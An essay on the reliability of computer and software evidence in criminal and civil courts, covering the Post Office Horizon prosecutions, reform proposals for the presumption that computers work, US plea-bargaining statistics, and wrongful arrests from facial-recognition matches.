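In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the test was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by bad data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule as "the computer is always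 right" unless someone can show otherwise.

In theory, a defendant can shift the burden back to the prosecution by showing that the software may have failed, without proving that it did. But sub-postmasters saw only a screen and some printouts. According to Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall explained that defendants had to tell the jury what was wrong with Horizon when all they could point to was the shortfalls. A shortfall looks the same to a jury whether a software error created it or somebody took the cash.

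Fujitsu's engineers kept records that might have shown whether a computer fault had caused a shortfall. English prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably help the defense, but the Post Office did not properly look for it. A defendant who asks a judge to order more disclosure must show reasonable cause to believe that the prosecutor has relevant material. Sub-postmasters therefore had to have some evidence of a fault to get the records they needed to find such evidence.

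### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra, who ran the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, got further than most in challenging Horizon. She admitted false accounting but denied stealing about £74,000. She had first blamed thefts by her staff, but her lawyers then learned that other sub-postmasters were complaining about Horizon and hired Charles McLachlan, a computing expert, to examine it.

McLachlan did not know which fault to look for, so he asked for access to a branch in the Midlands where errors seemed to be reproducible, and to the office in Chesterfield where Post Office staff reconciled and corrected branch accounts. He also asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, system change requests and release notes, which would have shown what had gone wrong before.

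Her lawyers received transaction records for part of the period but not the error log. They argued more than once that she could not have a fair trial without better disclosure, but the judges let the case continue.

At Guildford Crown Court in October 2010, the jury heard two experts, one of whom had seen far more of the Horizon system than the other. McLachlan could suggest ways Horizon might have produced a false shortfall, but he could not show that any of them had happened in West Byfleet. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, answered McLachlan's suggestions one by one. The jury also heard about one real bug, found at a branch in Falkirk, but Jenkins said there was no sign of it in the West Byfleet records.

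The prosecutor argued that Horizon was robust and that Misra would have noticed a computer problem. The judge reminded jurors that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. They convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

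Only weeks earlier, Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed another bug, which affected about 60 branches. It could make a branch's accounts appear to balance while the Post Office's central records showed a loss or a gain. The Post Office's criminal lawyers received a Fujitsu document describing the bug three days before the trial began, but nobody gave the document to Misra's lawyers.

That bug cannot have caused her shortfall, because it was in a newer version of Horizon that arrived after she had left the branch. But it contradicted the prosecutor's argument that a user would notice a fault. It would also have given McLachlan a documented example instead of a hypothesis, and given a judge a much better reason to order disclosure of the error log.

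In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs and had failed to tell the courts. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness. Misra learned of Clarke's advice only in 2020, when her case was before the Court of Appeal.

Her conviction resulted more directly from the Post Office withholding what her expert needed than from the presumption that computers work. The presumption does not fully explain the verdict, since prosecutors called a witness to defend Horizon and the jury heard an expert attack it. But it made withholding evidence safer for the Post Office, because a gap in the evidence about Horizon counted against the defendant.

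### What the civil action uncovered

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and about 550 others sued the Post Office together. A commercial funder paid their costs in return for a share of any winnings. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), their lawyers asked for the same error log that McLachlan had wanted. The Post Office resisted, disputing that the log was relevant and arguing that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually got it, along with a huge number of the tickets on which engineers had recorded individual faults.

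The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, could now search for faults across the whole network and trace how engineers had dealt with them. The parties' experts and the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, worked through a list of 29 bugs. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, testified that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. A current Fujitsu manager disputed this in a written statement, then had to correct the statement. Cross-examination worked much better than it had in Guildford because the lawyers had internal documents to put to the witnesses.

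Partway through the litigation, the Post Office tried to have Fraser removed for apparent bias. He refused to step down, and an appeals judge, Sir Peter Coulson, refused the Post Office permission to appeal. Coulson's decision was still causing controversy when Rose (2026) wrote about it in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*.

In December 2019 Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others, holding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

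Civil courts were not consistently better at catching these errors. In January 2007 the Post Office won a High Court judgment against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had represented himself, and the order to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. In an earlier civil dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, the court had the two sides share one expert, Jason Coyne, who reported that most of the faults he reviewed came from the system. The Post Office settled in 2004, so there was no judgment from which other sub-postmasters could learn what he had found.

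The *Bates* claimants had enough money and enough cases to challenge the Post Office. One person's shortfall might be theft or a mistake at the counter, but hundreds of similar complaints are hard to explain that way. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went to legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending "the indefensible", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

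The public inquiry has gone further still, gathering more evidence than any court could for a single theft charge. By mid-2025 it had held 226 days of hearings, taken oral evidence from 298 witnesses and disclosed 274,604 documents to the main participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

Penalties for those responsible have been slow to come. Police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending any charges, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* put the report's publication no earlier than September 2026.

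### Proposals to replace the presumption

Campaigners in the House of Lords tried to change the law by amending a data bill. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reproduces their amendment. In January 2025 the government instead asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. One peer called this "a backward step" in a speech published in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The call for evidence closed that April, and in September 2026 the government was still promising a summary of the responses "in due course".

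The peers tried again in 2026 with the Victims and Courts Bill.

| Proposal | When the prosecution would have to show reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment 61, February 2026 | Whenever it relied on a computer document, as under section 69 | Withdrawn |
| Amendment 21, March 2026 | When the defense could reasonably challenge the evidence and did so | Withdrawn |
| Suggestion by the justice minister, Baroness Levitt | When a conviction would rest solely or mainly on computer evidence | Not put into a bill |
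| Draft court rules, May 2026 | No new requirement, but better compliance with existing ones | Approved for consultation with peers |

Restoring section 69 would be the simplest change, but the section might not have helped Misra. Fujitsu's witnesses kept signing statements that the computer had been operating properly, in almost the same words as section 69, long after it was repealed. The Post Office also faces claims that an earlier program, Capture, produced false shortfalls in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal in 2026, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

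Levitt accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But in the February debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, she objected to Amendment 61 because computers now produce much of the routine evidence in criminal courts, including text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. Requiring proof for all of it, she argued, could bring the courts "to a standstill". The objection is serious, since a court gains nothing from hearing an engineer testify about a text message that both sides accept.

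Amendment 21 would have addressed much of this concern by admitting unchallenged evidence without proof. But it would also have admitted evidence that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. A judge in 2010 might well have thought this of Horizon evidence, since thousands of branches used the system every day. Baroness Kidron asked in March how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system, and the amendment left the answer to future court rules.

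Levitt's suggestion would reduce the number of cases further, though prosecutors could try to avoid it by pointing to other evidence. In the Post Office cases, they often had false accounts that the sub-postmaster had signed. Those accounts showed that the sub-postmaster had hidden a shortfall, but the only evidence that any money was missing came from Horizon.

Another way to limit the burden is to exclude simple devices. The Ministry of Justice proposed covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out what a device only records, such as emails and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyzer readouts, but a breath-testing machine calculates its result, and the calculation can go wrong, as it could in New Jersey's Alcotest. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, from academics who study AI in policing, instead favors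 scrutiny that increases with the complexity of the technology.

Lord Arbuthnot, another longtime campaigner, replied to the objection in the March debate published by Parallel Parliament. Citing a letter from Levitt, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt. This shows that stricter rules are workable, though French and German judges take a larger part in investigating the facts, so the work does not fall on the parties in the same way.

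Marshall and a group of computer scientists proposed a cheaper first step in 2020. A party relying on a computer system would disclose the system's known bugs, along with records of how the operator handles errors and security. The court would need fuller proof only if those records were missing or revealed a problem. A well-run company should already keep such records, so the cost would be modest. Of the proposals, this one most directly addresses the circular problem Misra faced, because a defendant would get the error log without first having to find an error. It would still depend on the company to hand over an honest and complete log.

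The government chose to work through court rules. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, according to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026 at 1.30 p.m* (2026). It approved a narrower draft to encourage compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003: one that sets conditions for admitting business records, and section 129, on proving the accuracy of information that people enter into machines. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not include the change.

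Even if the committee adopts it, the draft would do little about a program like Horizon. A sub-postmaster could enter every sale correctly and still see a false shortfall, because the software introduced the error afterward. The presumption would also remain in place, including in civil cases like the one in which Castleton faced the Post Office without a lawyer.

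## Cases that end before the evidence is tested

Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court examined the Horizon figures against them until years later. Most criminal cases in the United States also end in a guilty plea, often before anyone has checked the evidence.

### How few cases go to trial

In the year to September 2025, 97.7% of the 66,662 people sentenced in federal court had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Of those sentenced for immigration crimes, 0.3% had gone to trial, compared with 25% of those sentenced for murder.

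Those figures leave out defendants who were never sentenced. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense* covers all 82,042 federal defendants whose cases ended that year. About 92% pleaded guilty, 6.5% had their cases dismissed, and 1.9% went to trial, where judges and juries acquitted 192 people.

State courts handle far more criminal cases, and trials are rare there too. In Texas, about 262,000 felony cases ended in the year to August 2025, excluding requests to revoke probation, and juries reached a verdict in about 2,400 of them, or 0.9% (Texas Courts' *Felony Case Activity Detail*, 2025). In North Carolina, 498 of 26,079 felony convictions in fiscal 2024 came from jury trials (NC Criminal Law's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report*, 2025). Oregon tried a larger share of its felony cases, 4.6% in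 2024 (Oregon Courts' *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*).

Defense lawyers sometimes contest evidence before a guilty plea, as Hunter Anderson's lawyers did with TrueAllele's results. But the Texas figures suggest that pretrial fights over evidence are also uncommon. Judges there ruled on 2,752 motions to suppress evidence, about one for every 95 felony cases that ended. These motions usually argue that police obtained the evidence illegally, so challenges to a program's accuracy are probably much rarer.

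Civil trials have become even rarer. Only 0.4% of the 407,379 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The figure was 4.3% in 1990, according to its *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Neither table counts settlements, which the parties usually reach in private. The trial rate understates how often civil courts test evidence, because some cases that never reached trial ended only after a judge had examined the experts, as in the Army nurse's case, *LeDoux*.

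### Why a match can produce a guilty plea

Suppose a prosecutor offers an innocent man two years in prison, and he would get twelve if a jury convicted him. Counting only the years, he does better by pleading guilty whenever

plea sentence < chance of conviction × sentence after trial.

Here that means any chance of conviction above 2/12, or about 17%. Without a machine match, his lawyer might put the chance at 10%, and he would refuse the offer. A report that software matched his face or DNA could raise that estimate to 50%. The calculation depends on how a jury would probably view the match, so a wrong match can lead him to plead guilty as effectively as a right one.

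Testing the match takes time, and a defendant who cannot afford bail spends that time in jail. Francisco Arteaga pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail, still without the details that a court had ordered prosecutors to give him. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over evidence for attacking a witness's credibility before a defendant pleads guilty. A prosecutor could argue that such evidence includes a record of an analyst's past mistakes, although some states require more disclosure.

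Abebe and colleagues point out that the constitutional right to effective counsel may oblige defense lawyers to test forensic evidence before a plea. A defendant who pleads guilty normally gives up the right to challenge the evidence on appeal, so there is rarely a later chance to test it. The plea can also make the forensic tool look more accurate than it is, since police may count the conviction as proof that the match was correct.

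### Face recognition that nobody mentions

A defendant weighing a plea may not know that software identified him as a suspect. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Police had arrested hundreds of people after a facial recognition match and routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

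Police officers often obscured the role of facial recognition when they explained in public reports how they had identified a suspect, according to Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. Miami's assistant police chief had told a congressional panel that his department was the first to be fully open about using the technology. When the Washington Post showed him its findings, he acknowledged that officers might not always have told prosecutors they had used it. He said the department would train officers to record every use, but would let prosecutors decide what to tell defendants.

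The record can also stop mentioning that software was used as a case passes from one investigator to the next. In 2019 and 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to a national email list, and a person on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the investigator told police in the first county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, so police there may not have known there was a search to disclose.

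Williams spent six months in jail before the last charges ended. Yu and Wessler say that police concealed their reliance on the software when they applied for a warrant. Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, but nobody had checked whether she could have been in Maryland.

She is the fourteenth person on the ACLU's 2026 list of people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). His case brings the known total to at least 15. Other counts are lower. For example, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" for March 2026.

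Fifteen is small compared with the hundreds of arrests the Post found, but the people on these lists tend to have unusually good evidence of a mistake. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. Someone who resembled the suspect, lived nearby and had spent the evening at home alone would be much less likely to appear on a list, particularly if he had pleaded guilty. The true number could be far higher, but we have no good way to estimate it.

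In at least seven of the ACLU's cases, a witness had also picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The software searches for faces that look like the suspect's, so a witness can easily make the same mistake. The case then looks stronger than it is to a lawyer who knows only about the witness. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* describes a later Post investigation, which found that officers also regularly made arrests based on face recognition alone.

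### What stops public defenders

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, studied what happens when public defenders do know about the software. Between December 2022 and August 2023, they interviewed 13 public defenders and four technical or legal specialists who worked with them. They found participants through a defense lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not interview prosecutors, judges or laboratory staff. The study is good evidence of the obstacles defenders face, but it can't show how common each one is.

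Defenders and their clients were both short of time. Some defenders received information only just before trial, while their clients sat in custody. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost three-quarters of county defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanors per lawyer per year. A lawyer with 150 felonies a year has less than two working days for each.

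Payment problems made experts harder to find. One defender's court paid experts only at the end of a case, so the defender had to find people willing to wait. Many of those who understand the software work for the vendor or the government, and the few independent experts were overloaded. Some lawyers never looked for an expert. They saw a DNA match, assumed that the prosecution had a strong case, and moved on to a plea. Others had a laboratory report but didn't realize that software had produced the number in it.

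Defendants still faced problems after prosecutors agreed to give them access. Police in one place were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results from a face-recognition search. One vendor's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Some laboratories told prosecutors when the defense asked them to rerun a DNA program with different assumptions, which revealed the defense's strategy.

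Several participants said that when they came close to seriously challenging the evidence, the prosecutor or the vendor withdrew it, or the prosecutor offered a better deal. A lawyer must put the client first and will usually accept. But then nobody learns whether the software works, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again.

### Forensic evidence at the trials of innocent people

Going to trial does not guarantee that evidence is properly tested either. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read 137 transcripts from the trials of people later cleared by DNA testing. In each trial, forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution. In 82 of the trials (60%), an analyst had drawn conclusions that misstated the data or had no data behind them. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so the problem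 was not limited to a few rogue experts.

Most of the evidence concerned blood types or hair comparison. In some rape cases, for example, a sample contained so much of the victim's own material that it could not rule out any man, but the analyst told the jury that only a certain percentage of men could have left it. A defense expert could have corrected this in a few minutes using the laboratory's own results. Yet defense lawyers rarely questioned analysts about their invalid claims and rarely had experts of their own. When they did object, judges seldom helped.

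Every defendant in the study was innocent and had been convicted, so the 60% figure does not apply to trials in general. Most of the trials also took place in the 1980s and 1990s. But the charges were usually rape or murder, where the defense had the strongest reasons to pay for an expert, and a blood-type table is much easier to check than a face-recognition model.

### Following 1,000 faulty outputs

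Nobody has measured how many machine errors get past each stage of a case, so the rates below are assumptions. Some are probably generous. They apply to 1,000 faulty outputs that prosecutors want to use as evidence.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Outputs remaining | Exclusions if this rate alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors disclose the software's use | 40% | 400 | 40 |
| The defense contests the output | 20% | 80 | 80 |
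| A defense expert examines it | 40% | 32 | 40 |
| The judge excludes it | 50% | 16 | 32 |

The judge excludes 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16 outputs, even though every assumed rate is at least one in five. Some of the other 984 would do no harm, because a prosecutor might drop the case or a jury might not believe the output.

Doubling any one of the rates would double the number of exclusions, so the most important rate is the one with the most room to rise, which in this example is the share of outputs the defense contests. Stricter judges would help less, because only 32 of the faulty outputs reach them with an expert's analysis.

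Face recognition is different because police often leave it out of the record. If prosecutors disclosed only 10% of faulty matches, and the other rates stayed the same, judges would exclude four faulty matches. Contesting every disclosed match would raise that to 20, while disclosing every match instead would raise it to 40. These figures are too high, because a judge cannot exclude a match that police used only to find a suspect.

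### Whether one successful challenge protects everyone

Defenders of the adversarial process can reply that it doesn't need to catch every error. If 100 cases involve the same faulty program, and each has a 1.6% chance of ending in exclusion, the chance of at least one exclusion is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. Other lawyers can then cite the ruling, and police may stop using the program. Vendors and police who foresee this have a reason to be careful.

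New Jersey's Alcotest litigation worked roughly this way, since one case led to an order to repair a machine used across the state. But the argument applies only to faults that many cases share, so it doesn't help a defendant whose sample a technician swapped with someone else's.

A challenge to machine-generated evidence in one case has often had little effect on others. New York City's laboratory kept using its DNA program for about two years after a Brooklyn judge excluded the results, and judges have had to deal with Cybercheck one court at a time. In a case the Post Office settled in 2004, an expert blamed Horizon for a branch's losses, but the Horizon prosecutions continued for another decade.

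Vendors and prosecutors can also choose which challenges to fight. If they withdraw evidence when the defense is well prepared and go ahead when it isn't, most published rulings will favor the software. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of "repeat players" in 1974. A defendant has only one case and gains nothing from holding out for a ruling that might help other defendants.

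The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Robert Williams sued Detroit's police in 2021 over his arrest the year before, but they wrongly arrested Woodruff in 2023. A 2024 settlement had more effect. Detroit officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has enacted a similar rule. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Detroit's face-recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023 and credits the settlement and policy changes. Police elsewhere made three of the known wrongful arrests in 2025.

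More police departments may now have to pay for such mistakes. In November 2026, Judge Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit against a Kentucky detective proceed. ID Tech quotes the judge as ruling out arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Angela Lipps, whom marshals arrested in Tennessee on a North Dakota warrant, is seeking $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

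Most people who plead guilty cannot win these lawsuits. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a person generally cannot win damages on a claim that would imply a conviction was wrong until a court has overturned the conviction. The threat of a lawsuit may also encourage secrecy, because leaving the software out of a report is easier than checking a match properly. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local department already had a policy against treating a match as an identification.

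### Shared experts and testing before use

Defender offices could make better use of scarce expertise by sharing it. One of Jin and Salehi's participants said having experts in the office made a "night and day" difference, because lawyers could get an almost instant opinion on an argument. Other participants worked as go-betweens, explaining the technology to lawyers and the law to technologists. Most offices cannot afford such posts, but a state could fund one team to serve all its defender offices.

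A shared team would raise two rates in the calculation above, since lawyers are more likely to contest an output if an expert is available to examine it. Doubling both would increase the exclusions from 16 to 64. The team could also carry what it learned in cases that ended in a plea into later cases, unless a protective order prevented it, as one did for an expert in Anderson's case. But it could not help with software that nobody had disclosed.

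Jin and Salehi also support independent testing before police or laboratories use a program in real cases. This would protect people who plead guilty, and it would not depend on a lawyer deciding to challenge the evidence. Testers would have to include difficult samples as well as easy ones and repeat the test after major updates to the program. Judges might treat a pass as a reason to refuse the defense its own test, which would be a mistake if the defendant's sample was unlike any the testers had used.

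Such testing can miss errors in how police use a tool, as it has with face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests these algorithms, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best ones now show very small differences between demographic groups. Police have still arrested innocent people, often because they treated a lookalike as an identification. A better test would include the officers. Testers could give them photographs of people who are not in the database and count how often they still name a suspect.

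Restricting the use of face matches in arrest warrant applications would address that mistake more directly, and a legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to do so. A judge could then demand other evidence before anyone went to jail or had to consider a plea. But the judge would have to know about the match, and according to Yu and Wessler, the police who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest kept the match in her case from the court.
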